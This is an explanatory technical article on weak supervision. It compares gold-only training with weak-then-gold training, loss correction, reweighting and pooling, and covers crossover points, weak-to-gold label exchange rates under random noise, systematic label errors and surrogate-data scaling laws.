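# How many trusted labels it takes to correct weak labels, compared with training on the trusted labels alone

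## What is compared, and how the comparison is drawn

Supervised learning fits a model to labeled examples, and the labels are often the expensive part. Weak supervision reduces this expense by taking labels from a cheap source, such as keyword rules, the text around an image on a web page, untrained annotators or a smaller model, and accepting that many of them will be wrong. Usually a few reliable labels exist as well, because someone needed them to test the system. The developer then has a large unreliable set and a small reliable one, and has to decide how to use the small one.

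Suppose a company has 20,100 customer complaints to sort into five categories. A small language model labels 20,000 of them and gets roughly four in five right. An expert labels the remaining 100. The expert's labels are called gold labels, meaning that the methods below treat them as correct, although experts also make mistakes. The small model's labels are called weak labels. The 100 complaints with gold labels form the trusted set, the small model is the weak supervisor, and the larger pretrained model that the company wants to use is the strong model.

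### Seven ways to train the strong model

Weak-only training is the reference point because it uses no gold labels. The company fine-tunes the strong model on the 20,000 weak labels without correcting the errors. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, trained RoBERTa-base, a 2019 language model, on labels that came mostly from simple rules. Early in training, the model could be more accurate than the rules, but it later drifted toward their mistakes.

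In gold-only training, the company fine-tunes the strong model on the 100 expert labels and discards the other 20,000. The training data contains no errors, but there is very little of it. Gold-only training differs from the "ceiling" in studies of strong models that learn from weak ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) defines the ceiling as the strong model trained on the same examples as in weak-label training, but with a correct label on each, which would take 20,000 gold labels in the complaints case.

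Weak-then-gold training first trains the model on the weak labels, then continues training it on the 100 gold labels. Zhu and colleagues call this continuous fine-tuning, and *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) calls it sequential SFT (supervised fine-tuning). The second stage is meant to correct errors the model learned in the first. In *Named Entity Recognition with Small Strongly Labeled and Large Weakly Labeled Data* (2021), for example, the weak labels missed many of the names in a text and almost never used the "miscellaneous" category. A final round of training on a limited number of gold labels easily fixed these systematic errors. *Label-Efficient School Detection from Aerial Imagery via Weakly Supervised Pretraining and Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the same method with 50 to 100 hand-labeled training images.

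Pooling trains on both sets in one run. Zhu and colleagues tried two versions. The first mixed the gold examples into the weak ones. With 100 gold complaints among 20,100, only about one in seven batches of 32 would contain any gold examples. The second filled half of every batch with gold examples, which in the complaints case would repeat each of them 200 times per pass through the weak set. Both versions did worse than weak-then-gold training in most of their comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin.

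The remaining three methods are corrections. They keep the weak labels and use the gold ones to limit the damage.

Loss correction assumes that the weak supervisor confuses categories at steady rates. The company uses the 100 gold complaints to estimate how often a billing complaint is recorded as a delivery complaint, and does the same for every other pair of categories. These rates form a corruption matrix, whose entry (i, j) is the probability that true class i is recorded as class j. The training loss on weak labels then accounts for these rates. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, proposed the version called Gold Loss Correction, which estimates the rates from a trusted set.

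Reweighting changes how much each weak label counts in training without changing the label itself. In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) recompute the weights at every training step, raising a weakly labeled example's weight if learning from it would also reduce the error on the trusted set and lowering it otherwise.

In relabeling, the company trains a model on the trusted set, uses it to predict categories for the 20,000 weakly labeled complaints, and either replaces the weak labels with these predictions or blends the two. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly trains the strong model on improved labels instead of the raw weak ones.

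### Three jobs for one gold label

These seven descriptions use gold labels in three ways. Gold labels can train the model, as in gold-only and weak-then-gold training. They can be used to estimate a correction, either a corruption matrix or a set of weights. They can also be used to choose settings, such as the learning rate or when to stop training. This last use is easy to overlook, and it matters more than usual with weak labels, because a model that trains too long ends up copying the labels' errors. The developer therefore checks the model against gold labels during training and keeps the version that did best.

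An experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows how much this last job matters. They took several methods that nominally train on weak labels alone and chose the settings in three ways: with a gold validation set, with a weakly labeled validation set, and at random. With gold validation labels, every method beat the weak labels it had learned from. With weak validation labels, the methods barely beat their weak training labels, and the chosen settings were no better than random ones. So these methods did use gold labels, sometimes a great many. AGNews, the news-topic dataset in the benchmark, comes with 12,000 gold validation labels beside its 96,000 weak training labels, and a developer who had that many gold labels could train on them directly.

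Labels used to train a model may not be usable for other purposes, such as deciding when to stop training. If the model has trained on the 100 expert labels until it reproduces them, its accuracy on those 100 is near perfect and no longer indicates how well it will do on new complaints. The company can hold back 30 labels for checking and train on 70, or fix the number of training steps in advance and train on all 100. Zhu and colleagues took the second approach for gold-only training, with fixed settings and 6,000 steps throughout, so their gold-only results use no labels for selection.

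Trusted labels can sometimes be used twice without harm. Gold Loss Correction uses the same trusted set to estimate the corruption matrix and then as training data. This works because the network used for the estimate has so far trained only on the weak labels. Ren and colleagues likewise assume that the clean set that guides the example weights is also part of the training set. But the second use may help less than the first. When Zhu and colleagues took a model trained with this reweighting method and fine-tuned it on the gold labels that had guided the weights, accuracy improved less than it did for other methods, and on two datasets it fell. They suggest that reweighting had already captured most of the benefit of those labels.

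Papers count gold labels differently, which changes what "100 gold labels" means. For the strong model, Mallen and Belrose count both training and early-stopping labels toward the budget. *Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses one validation set both to decide when to stop the weak stage and as training data for the gold stage, and counts it once. The school-detection study shrinks the gold training set to 50 images but keeps the validation set the same size, so its headline number excludes the labels that guide fine-tuning. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses gold labels only to set how many weak labels to keep, not to train the strong model or pick out examples. The weak supervisor may also have needed gold labels of its own, and Mallen and Belrose's needed 8,000.

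### Reading a sample-efficiency curve

A sample-efficiency curve plots test-set performance against the number of gold labels. The table below lists points on such curves for the complaints case. All of its figures are invented.

| Gold labels | Weak-only | Gold-only | Weak-then-gold | Loss correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 74 | 56 | 76 | 77 |
| 50 | 74 | 69 | 79 | 80 |
| 100 | 74 | 78 | 82 | 82 |
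| 200 | 74 | 84 | 85 | 84 |
| 400 | 74 | 88 | 88 | 85 |
| 800 | 74 | 91 | 90 | 86 |

*Invented test accuracy in percent; the 20,000 weak labels are the same in every row.*

Weak-only training has a flat curve because it uses no gold labels. Gold-only training starts far below it and passes it somewhere between 50 and 100 gold labels. The crossover point is the number of gold labels at which gold-only training catches up with the best method that also uses the weak labels. Here it is 400, where gold-only and weak-then-gold training both reach 88 percent. Gold-only training catches up with loss correction at 200, so a paper that left out weak-then-gold training would report a crossover point half as large. Zhang and colleagues, whose benchmark centres on crossover points, compare gold-only training with the better of weak-only and weak-then-gold training. They leave out the corrections, and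 including a good one could only raise their crossover points.

A crossover point is imprecise. Near the crossing the curves run almost parallel, so a difference of one point, well within the variation between training runs, can move it by hundreds of labels. It also depends on the measure of performance. One of the datasets in Zhang and colleagues is Claude9, a set of sentences from terms of service in which more than 90 percent of the examples belong to a single class. With 200 gold labels, weak-then-gold training reaches an accuracy of 0.914 and gold-only training 0.913. On macro-averaged F1, which gives every class equal weight, the same two methods score 0.558 and 0.349. The weak labels therefore add almost nothing to accuracy on this dataset but raise F1 substantially, and the F1 curves have not crossed when the gold labels run out.

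### Two questions that are easy to confuse

The comparison tests whether weak labels add anything to gold labels alone, and whether a correction adds anything to weak-then-gold training. In the invented table's row for 100 gold labels, weak-then-gold training scores 82, four points more than gold-only training, so the weak labels help. Loss correction also scores 82, so the correction adds nothing there. If a paper reported only gold-only training and loss correction, a reader would naturally credit the four-point gain to the correction, even though training on the weak labels and then the gold labels would have done as well.

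Some published comparisons have left out weak-then-gold training. Hendrycks and colleagues compared their method with training on the trusted set alone, training on all the data without correction, and several rival corrections. Their results help show whether weak labels can help and which corrections work better, but not whether a correction was needed. Zhu and colleagues did include weak-then-gold training, and with that step the more elaborate methods mostly lost their advantage over plain weak-only training. Their experiments cover rule-written labels on English text, so the result may not hold for corrections in general, but it is a good reason to include weak-then-gold training as the baseline.

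### Totals, per-class counts and fractions

Authors count gold labels in different units, depending on their set-up. Annotators charge by the label, so a budget is stated as a total. A count per class is a fairer measure of how little evidence there is, because a classifier needs examples of every class and each row of a corruption matrix is estimated from the gold examples of one class. Researchers who plant errors start with a fully labeled dataset and corrupt most of it, so they report the share they left clean. Hendrycks and colleagues call this share the trusted fraction, t/(t+u), for t trusted and u untrusted examples.

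Multiplying a fraction by the size of the whole dataset gives a total, and dividing that total by the number of classes gives a count per class. The table shows these conversions for the complaints and for datasets from three of the papers above.

| Dataset | As stated | Total | Per class | Share of all training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints, 5 classes | 100 labels | 100 | 20 | 0.5% |
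| CIFAR-10 images, 10 classes | 5% trusted | 2,500 | 250 | 5% |
| CIFAR-100 images, 100 classes | 5% trusted | 2,500 | 25 | 5% |
| IMDb film reviews, 2 classes | 10 per class | 20 | 10 | 0.1% |
| ChemProt chemical relations, 10 classes | 10 per class | 100 | 10 | 0.8% |
| Banking77 customer queries, 77 classes | whole validation set | 1,000 | 13 | 10% |

Two findings can look further apart than they are when one counts labels per class and the other counts total labels. Zhu and colleagues report that training on the trusted labels alone often overtakes elaborate weak-label methods at about 10 labels per class. Zhang and colleagues report that on Banking77 it still lags at 1,000 labels. Part of the difference is real, but Banking77 has 77 classes, so 1,000 labels is only about 13 per class.

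Per-class counts can mislead when classes are uneven. For unbalanced data, Zhu and colleagues draw N times C examples at random, where C is the number of classes, so N is only an average. On Claude9, the 200 gold labels average 22 per class. If nine in ten fall in the dominant class, the other eight classes share about 20 labels, two or three each. When the task is to mark names in text, the usual unit is the sentence, and one sentence can contain several labels.

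None of these counts includes the price of the weak labels. Mallen and Belrose convert both kinds of label into money, assuming that a gold label costs $1 and, in their main setting, that a weak label costs $0.10. At those prices, the company's 20,000 weak labels cost as much as 2,000 gold ones, which is five times the crossover point in the invented table. A company can rely on the crossover point if it already has its weak labels or gets them for almost nothing. Otherwise, it should compare what each method achieves for the same money.

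## How many weak labels equal one gold label when errors are random

To compare weak and gold labels at equal cost, a developer has to know how many weak labels carry as much information as one gold label. That number depends on the kind of mistakes the weak supervisor makes. The simplest assumption is that it makes them at random, with the same probability on every input. Angluin and Laird introduced this model in 1988 as random classification noise, and much of the later theory builds on it. The assumption favors weak labels, because random mistakes average out, and it allows an exact calculation.

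### The exchange rate

Reduce the company's problem to one yes-or-no question: is this complaint about billing? Take a group of complaints so alike that the strong model cannot tell them apart, and let p be the share that really are about billing. Where the wording is clear, p is close to 0 or 1. Where it is vague, p may be 0.5. An expert who labels one complaint from the group answers yes with probability p. The weak supervisor gives the correct answer with probability 1 − e and the opposite one with probability e, so it answers yes with probability

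q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

As p goes from 0 to 1, q only goes from e to 1 − e. If e = 0.3, q goes from 0.3 to 0.7.

Fisher information measures how precisely one observation pins down an unknown number. With n independent observations, the best unbiased estimate has a variance of 1 divided by n times the information. A gold label carries information 1/(p(1 − p)) about p. A weak label carries 1/(q(1 − q)) about q, and converting that into information about p multiplies it by the square of the slope, (1 − 2e)². The weak label therefore carries (1 − 2e)²/(q(1 − q)), and the number of weak labels that match one gold label is

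q(1 − q) / ((1 − 2e)² p(1 − p))

At e = 0.3 and p = 0.5, this gives 0.25/(0.16 × 0.25), or 6.25 weak labels per gold label. With 100 gold labels, the company estimates p with a standard error of 0.05. With 625 weak labels, it estimates q with a standard error of 0.02, and dividing by 0.4 to convert back to p gives the same standard error of 0.05.

When 30 percent of the labels are wrong, a group that tilts slightly toward billing shows only 0.4 of its tilt in the weak labels, while their random scatter is as large as that of gold labels. It therefore takes 1/0.4², or 6.25, weak labels to equal one gold label. *NCSAM Noise-Compensated Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Noisy Label Learning* (2026) contains a bound in which n labels with a share α of errors have an effective sample size of n(1 − α), which would put the figure at 1.4. But its proof splits the data into correct and incorrect labels,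 which a developer cannot do.

| Flip probability e | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 10 | 46 |
| 0.3 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 29 | 134 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 39 | 127 | 607 |

*Weak labels that match one gold label in estimating p, calculated from the formula above.*

If the company's 20,000 weak labels are wrong a fifth of the time on the billing question, they would match about 7,200 gold labels when every group is evenly split, and about 1,900 when every group has p = 0.95. At Mallen and Belrose's main prices, weak labels are better value wherever the table shows less than 10.

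### Why near-certain labels are hard to replace

The rate gets worse from left to right in the table because flips add a fixed amount of scatter. A little algebra shows that q(1 − q) equals e(1 − e) + (1 − 2e)²p(1 − p), so the exchange rate can also be written as

1 + e(1 − e) / ((1 − 2e)² p(1 − p))

The numerator, e(1 − e), is the variance from the weak supervisor's mistakes, and it is the same for every group. The factor p(1 − p) in the denominator is the variance of the gold labels, which shrinks to zero as p approaches 1. In a group where experts would nearly always give the same answer, one gold label is nearly enough to show that answer, but a weak label is as likely to be wrong as in any other group.

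At p = 1 the formula gives infinity, which overstates the problem, because a classifier only has to decide whether p is above one half, not estimate it. With e = 0.3 and p = 0.95, a single gold label matches the group's majority class 95 percent of the time, and a majority vote needs about 20 weak labels to be as reliable. At p = 0.99 it needs a little over 30 weak labels to match one gold label, against 134 in the table. So weak labels lose value on clear cases, but for classification they lose much less than the Fisher calculation suggests.

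### What the theorems guarantee

The calculation so far covers one group of inputs, but Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) proved a guarantee for training a whole two-class classifier in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. They replace the loss on each weakly labeled example with (1 − e) times the loss for the recorded label, minus e times the loss for the opposite label, all divided by 1 − 2e. At e = 0.3, this corrected loss is 1.75 times the loss for the recorded label minus 0.75 times the loss for the opposite label. Averaged over the random flips, it equals the loss on the true label, so training on enough weak labels leads to the same classifier as training on gold ones.

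The corrected loss varies more from example to example, which increases the model-complexity term in the paper's error bound by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e). For linear classifiers, that term shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels, so canceling the factor takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. When e = 0.3, that is 6.25 times as many, the same as in the evenly split group.

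An upper bound cannot show that the extra labels are necessary, because a better method might not need them. In *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels*, van Rooyen and Williamson (2018) proved a lower bound that holds for every learning algorithm. On problems where error falls with the square root of the sample size, their result implies that the developer needs at least 1/(1 − 2e) times as many weak labels, or 2.5 times at e = 0.3. They could not tell whether the gap between their upper and lower bounds came from the problem or from their techniques. A later lower bound, in *Label Noise* (2024), contains a term proportional to 1/(κ√n), where κ is a threshold on how much of the gap between classes survives in the weak labels. Under equal random flips, the share that survives is 1 − 2e, so the form of this term matches the squared rate, but its constant is unknown.

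These bounds cover the worst case, which for classification means inputs whose true label is almost equally likely to be either class. For tasks that some rule in the model class solves perfectly, van Rooyen and Williamson show that error can fall in proportion to 1/n with weak labels as well as with gold ones, with a constant that grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)² under equal flips. The number of weak labels needed to match one gold label therefore stays finite even when every true label is certain. In the same setting, *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) shows that malicious label noise is statistically no harder than random flips.

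Van Rooyen and Williamson also derive a purchasing rule from their bounds. A buyer should spend as much of the budget as possible on the type of label that contributes most per dollar before moving to the next best. The rule assumes that the flip rates are known and the errors are random, in which case enough weak labels can do anything gold labels can, and the choice depends only on price. It would be odd advice for most real projects, which want some of each type.

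### Where gold labels become necessary

When the flip rates are equal, the company does not need to know e. If p is above one half, q is too, so a model trained on enough weak labels alone gives the right answer for every group.

Some older methods are exceptions. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) examines linear discriminant analysis, which fits a bell-shaped cloud to each class and classifies new inputs by comparing the clouds. This method can go wrong under equal flips when the classes are unbalanced. If 90 percent of examples belong to one class and e = 0.3, nearly four in five examples labeled as the rare class really belong to the common one, which badly distorts the rare class's cloud.

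Unequal rates are more troublesome. Write e0 for the probability that a true no is recorded as a yes, and e1 for the probability that a true yes is recorded as a no. Then q = e0 + (1 − e0 − e1)p, and at p = 0.5 this equals

(1 + e0 − e1)/2

The company should apply this cutoff to predictions of the weak label. Natarajan and colleagues derived the same value and showed that weighting the two kinds of mistake accordingly during training has the same effect as moving the cutoff. At e0 = 0.4 and e1 = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.65. A model that keeps it at 0.5 predicts yes for every group with p above 0.2, which is wrong for the groups with p between 0.2 and 0.5.

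How much this matters depends on how many inputs fall in that band. If nearly every complaint is clear, with p below 0.05 or above 0.95, then q is below 0.43 or above 0.87, and a cutoff of 0.5 separates the two groups as well as 0.65 does. The uncorrected model fails completely only when one of the error rates exceeds one half. With e0 = 0.6 and e1 = 0.1, the correct cutoff is 0.75, but q is 0.6 even for a group with no billing complaints, so the uncorrected model answers yes to everything.

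Weak labels alone cannot determine the cutoff without further assumptions. Suppose 65 percent of the weak labels in a group are yes. That fits p = 0.5 with error rates of 0.4 on true noes and 0.1 on true yeses, p = 0.75 with both rates at 0.2, or p = 0.65 with no errors. Another million weak labels would make the 65 percent estimate more precise but would not show which case is true. A few gold labels resolve the ambiguity, and when errors are random, this is the only task that requires them.

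There are two ways around this. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) point out in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* that some goals do not depend on the cutoff. A developer who only needs to rank complaints by how likely they are to concern billing can use weak labels directly, because q rises whenever p does. Weak labels can also be used directly to minimize the balanced error rate, the average of the two classes' error rates.

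The other way is to estimate the flip rates from the weak labels by assuming that the true labels of some inputs are certain. If the data contain complaints with p = 0 and others with p = 1, the lowest value of q is e0 and the highest is 1 − e1. Menon and colleagues estimate the rates from the outputs of a model fitted to the weak labels. This approach can slow learning when few inputs have certain labels. *Classification with unknown class-conditional label noise on non-compact feature spaces* (2019) gives a lower bound on error with one part for learning the classifier and another for estimating the flip rates. Where the true probabilities approach 0 and 1 only gradually, the second part dominates and learning is slower than with gold labels.

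### The cost of learning the rates

For K classes, the two rates become the corruption matrix, which has K² entries. Each row sums to 1, so only K(K − 1) entries are free. That is 2 for a yes-or-no question, 20 for the company's five categories and 5,852 for the 77 classes of Banking77. Each gold label of class i helps to estimate all of row i, so the relevant number is n, the number of gold labels per class, rather than the number of free entries.

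The simplest way to estimate the weak supervisor's confusion matrix is to count how it labeled the n gold examples of each class. An entry with true value c has a standard error of √(c(1 − c)/n). At c = 0.7 and n = 10, that is about 0.14, so estimates would typically fall between about 0.55 and 0.85. The standard error falls to about 0.06 with 50 gold labels per class and 0.05 with 100.

An error of 0.14 may still be small enough for classification. With rates of 0.4 and 0.1 again and 10 gold labels per class, the estimated cutoff corresponds to a true probability of 0.5 give or take 0.18, while the uncorrected model's cutoff corresponds to 0.2. So 20 gold labels in total give a rough correction that is usually better than none, and 50 per class narrow the margin to 0.08. Natarajan and colleagues tested the effect of wrong flip rates by misstating them by up to 0.4 on six small datasets,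 and accuracy mostly stayed close to what it was with the true rates.

In their main experiments, they chose the rates by cross-validation on the noisy data, which uses no gold labels. This is risky when the rates are unequal. If the score is plain agreement with the weak labels, cross-validation favors the uncorrected cutoff, because that cutoff best predicts the weak labels. A later, longer paper by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (2018), also mentions domain knowledge and a separate estimator as sources for the rates.

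Gold Loss Correction uses the gold examples more efficiently than counting does. Hendrycks and colleagues train a network on the weak labels, then fill in row i of the matrix by averaging the network's predicted probabilities over the gold examples of class i. Counting uses only one random weak label per gold example, whereas the network's prediction summarizes thousands of weak labels on similar inputs.

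If errors depend only on the true class, and every input has a certain true class, then a perfect network predicts the same weak-label probabilities for every example of class i, and those probabilities are row i of the matrix. One gold example per class would then be enough to recover the whole matrix. No real network is perfect, and Hendrycks and colleagues say their estimate works when the network predicts the weak labels well, each class has enough trusted examples, and the weak label is independent of the true label once the input is known. That independence is guaranteed when the true classes are certain. The square-root formula is therefore best read as describing the crude method.

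Van Rooyen and Williamson suggest using a gold sample to choose among models. The developer lists plausible matrices, trains one model on the weak labels for each, and keeps the model that best predicts the gold labels. The number of gold labels needed to choose reliably grows only with the logarithm of the number of matrices.

### Rates compared with the classifier itself

Correcting weak labels seems to require estimating far fewer numbers than learning the classifier does. RoBERTa-base, the language model Zhu and colleagues used in their experiments, represents each text as 768 numbers. For five categories, a linear classifier on top of these has 3,840 weights, while the corruption matrix has 20 free entries. More important, the matrix does not grow when the task becomes harder or the model larger. When errors are random, the weights can be fitted with weak labels, and gold labels are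 needed only to estimate the 20 matrix entries, which weak labels cannot provide.

This argument is strongest for a model that learns from scratch, which was the usual case when most of this theory appeared. A pretrained model has already learned most of what it needs, so its number of weights greatly overstates how many labels fine-tuning takes. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, gold-only training often pulled ahead at about 10 gold labels per class, which is also roughly the minimum for estimating a usable error matrix. Estimating the errors therefore takes about as many gold labels as it takes to make the weak labels unnecessary. The comparison is even tighter with many classes, since 10 gold labels per class would use up most of the validation set on Banking77.

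Weak and gold labels can also be combined without a correction. In *Strength from Weakness*, Robinson, Jegelka and Sra (2020) analyze a method that learns features from the weak labels and then fits a final predictor on those features with gold labels, which is similar to weak-then-gold training. Suppose error on the weak task falls as one over the square root of the number of weak labels. They show that with at least on the order of n² categorical weak labels for n gold ones, the excess error can fall as 1/n instead of 1/√n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching an excess error of 0.1 would take 10 gold labels instead of 100.

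In this result, weak labels make each gold label more useful, and the number of weak labels required grows with the square of the number of gold labels, or about 10,000 for 100 gold labels and a million for 1,000. No fixed number of weak labels therefore equals one gold label. The weak labels need not be noisy copies of the gold ones. Hashtags on photographs would do, provided that features which predict the hashtags also predict the true label. The result relies on this substantive assumption instead of assuming that errors are random.

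### The condition behind the exchange rate

Every number in the table, and the small number of trusted labels needed to estimate the corruption matrix, depends on errors being random given the true class. If the weak supervisor always misreads a certain kind of complaint, more weak labels for those complaints repeat the mistake. The lower bound in *Label Noise* has an additional term for such errors, and adding weak labels doesn't reduce it.

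Weak validation labels offer a simple test of whether real weak labels meet the condition. If labels are flipped at random with equal probability e, a model with true accuracy a agrees with them at a rate of e + (1 − 2e)a, so a better model also scores better on weak validation labels. Dorner and Hardt, cited in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025), even argue that for comparing two binary classifiers it is better to collect more noisy labels than to clean the existing ones. Yet Zhu and colleagues found that weak validation labels were no better than chance at picking settings. Random flips shrink the differences between models, which could hide them on a small validation set, but the AGNews validation set is large. The likelier explanation is that rule-written labels are wrong in patterns, and a model that copies those patterns scores well against them.

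## What gold labels are worth when the weak labels err systematically

Suppose the company's weak supervisor labels every complaint that mentions a parcel as a delivery problem, even when the customer is complaining about paying twice. A strong model trained on these labels learns to make the same error, and ten times as many labels would only reinforce it. This error is systematic, meaning that it depends on the input and recurs on similar inputs. Unlike random errors, systematic errors do not average out, so they limit how much weak labels can help, however many there are.

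### A model of the crossover

Let the strong model have d parameters, and let its risk be the expected squared distance between the fitted parameters and the best ones. With n gold labels and noise variance s² per label, gold-only training has risk

V = d·s²/n

Weak-only training behaves differently. As weak labels accumulate, the scatter in the fitted parameters disappears, but they settle in the wrong place. The risk levels off at B², the squared distance from that place to the best parameters. Gold-only training catches up with weak-only training when V equals B², which happens at

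n* = d·s²/B²

A developer can also average the two solutions, with weight α on the weak one and 1 − α on the gold one. The gold solution's error is zero on average and unrelated to the weak solution's bias, so the risk of the average is (1 − α)²V + α²B². It is smallest at α = V/(V + B²), where it equals

V·B²/(V + B²) = d·s²/(n + n*)

The right-hand form has a simple reading. Unlimited weak labels are worth n* additional gold labels, however many the developer already has.

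The table uses d·s² = 100 and B² = 0.5, which gives n* = 200.

| Gold labels | Gold-only risk | Weak-only risk | Ideal α | Risk at ideal α | Risk at estimated α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.000 | 0.500 | 0.91 | 0.455 | 0.546 |
| 50 | 2.000 | 0.500 | 0.80 | 0.400 | 0.433 |
| 200 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.256 |
| 800 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| 2,000 | 0.050 | 0.500 | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.046 |

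*Calculated from the formulas above. The last column assumes d = 100 and s² = 1 and uses a rule explained below.*

Compared with using the better single source, combining gold and weak labels halves the risk at 200 gold labels but reduces it by only about 9 percent at 20 and at 2,000. Choosing the right source matters far more at these extremes. With 20 gold labels, a developer who ignores the weak labels has eleven times the risk of one who combines the two ideally.

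With ideal weighting, gold-only training never matches training on both sets, because the weak labels are always worth an extra 200 gold labels. At 5,000 gold labels, that advantage reduces the risk by only 4 percent, which an experiment would struggle to detect. Measured curves therefore appear to meet even when the weak labels still help a little.

A finite set of weak labels is worth fewer than n* gold labels. If random noise means that k weak labels carry the information of one gold label, m weak labels are worth 1/(1/n* + k/m) gold labels. For 30 percent random flips in an evenly split group, k is 6.25. With that k and the systematic error from the example, 2,000 weak labels are worth 123 gold labels, 20,000 are worth 188 and 80,000 are worth 197. Quadrupling the company's 20,000 weak labels would therefore add the equivalent of about nine gold labels.

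### Finding the weight

The ideal weight depends on B², which can't be estimated from weak labels alone, so the developer has to estimate it from the same few gold labels.

Pooling avoids the problem by weighting each kind of label by its count. With 100 gold and 20,000 weak complaints in one training set, the weak ones together get a weight of 0.995, but the best weight in the example is 0.67. If both kinds of label are equally noisy, the risk is 0.50 instead of 0.33. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, show that in general, as the amount of surrogate data grows, the risk of unweighted pooling approaches the risk of training on the surrogate data alone.

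The weight α does not need to be exact, because any value below twice the ideal still beats gold-only training. This range is wide when gold labels are scarce but narrow when they are plentiful. At 2,000 gold labels, a default weight of 0.5 would give a risk of 0.14, nearly three times that of gold-only training.

The weight α can be estimated from the squared distance D² between the two solutions. On average D² is V + B², so V/D² is a reasonable guess at α. Willard James and Charles Stein published a slightly more cautious version in 1961, which sets α to (d − 2)·s²/(n·D²). The last column of the table gives its risk. With 200 or more gold labels, estimating the weight adds almost no risk. With 20, it adds more risk than combining the solutions removes, and the company would do better to use the weak-only model. The estimate is good here because D² sums over 100 parameters. With only one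 or two parameters, no rule is guaranteed to beat gold-only training for every possible bias.

Weak-then-gold training can be read as an approximate way of setting α through the length of the second stage. That stage starts at the weak solution and moves toward the gold one, so stopping early leaves the model in between. If the gold loss is equally curved in every direction, t steps at a learning rate of 0.01 leave a share 0.99^t of the weak solution. Reaching the ideal weight then takes about 10 steps with 20 gold labels, 69 with 200, and about 240 with 2,000. The second stage should therefore run longer when there are more gold labels.

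Real losses curve more in some directions than in others, which probably helps because gradient descent can then correct some directions more than others, while a single α treats them all the same. Gradient descent quickly corrects the parameters that the gold examples constrain well and leaves the others near their weak values. In a linear model with more parameters than gold labels, the weights never move in some directions, so part of the weak solution remains even if the second stage runs to convergence.

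### Jain and colleagues' scaling law

Jain and colleagues tested weighted training on real data. They call the scarce examples original and the cheap ones surrogate, and they give the surrogate set a total weight α in the training loss. For smooth losses, with large samples and few parameters, they recover the formula above. For other cases they propose a scaling law. Write G(n) for the excess error of training on n original examples alone, W(m) for the excess error of training on m surrogate examples alone, and F for the floor that W(m) approaches. The law is

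excess error ≈ α²F + [α²(W(m) − F)^(1/β) + (1 − α)²G(n)^(1/β)]^β

The exponent β describes how fast learning goes: G(n) falls in proportion to n^(−β). Setting β = 1 gives the simple model.

The law also predicts how much surrogate data is worth collecting. The developer trains a few models on original data only and a few on surrogate data only, then fits a curve to each set of results. From the two curves, the developer can predict the best α and the resulting error for any m, and stop collecting surrogate data when the predicted error flattens out.

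One experiment used IMDB film reviews as the original data and Rotten Tomatoes reviews as the surrogate data. Weighted training on both beat training on either source alone, and with the best weight, its error fell whenever either dataset grew. Without weighting, adding surrogate reviews sometimes increased the error. The law predicted the error reasonably well across different weights, which is a demanding test because scaling laws usually don't account for such settings.

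The fitted exponent β was 1.55 for a model that predicts cancer progression from gene activity, 0.40 for a small image network on CIFAR-10, and 0.27 for logistic regression on the IMDB reviews. Halving the floor F doubles the number of gold labels at which gold-only training catches up with weak-only training if β = 1, but multiplies it by 13 if β = 0.27. A lower exponent also reduces the gain from combining gold and weak labels. With unlimited surrogate data, the law gives an improvement in excess error at the crossover of about 9 percent at β = 0.27 and about 18 percent at β = 0.40, against 50 percent in the simple model.

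These experiments test the weighting more directly than they test weak labels. The bias in the Rotten Tomatoes data came from using a different set of reviews, not from a weak supervisor's guesses. The CIFAR-10 experiment is closer to the company's problem. In it, a network trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images labeled 50,000 surrogate images from CIFAR-100, which shares no classes with CIFAR-10. The weak labels therefore depend on 10,000 gold labels that n does not count. The IMDB experiment also set aside 10,000 gold reviews for validation.

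Jain and colleagues found that even unrelated surrogate data can help. In a simulated regression with 500 parameters and 1,000 original examples, they made the surrogate data's true parameters orthogonal to those of the original data. A model trained on the surrogate data alone had an excess error of 2, while a model with every parameter set to zero would have had 1. Adding the surrogate data to the original examples with the right weight still reduced the error.

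They trace this to Stein's paradox. A noisy estimate of many numbers at once is, on average, too far from any fixed point chosen in advance, so pulling it slightly toward that point reduces the total error. Here the fixed point is the surrogate solution. Zero is a better fixed point in this simulation, which makes the finding less useful than it sounds. The gold-only risk is about 1, and by the simple formula the ideal pull lowers it to about 0.67 toward the unrelated surrogate solution and to 0.50 toward zero. Ordinary weight decay pulls toward zero and needs no surrogate data. To show that weak labels carry information about the task, an experiment has to compare them with well-tuned regularization.

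### How weak labels count in theories of transfer

In the simple model, weak labels together have a fixed value once there are enough of them. Theories of transfer learning, which describe how data from one source help with a task defined by another, cover cases between this and one where every weak label is worth the same fraction of a gold label. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) studies classification with a fixed class of predictors. Its source data correspond to the weakly labeled data here, and its target data to the gold data.

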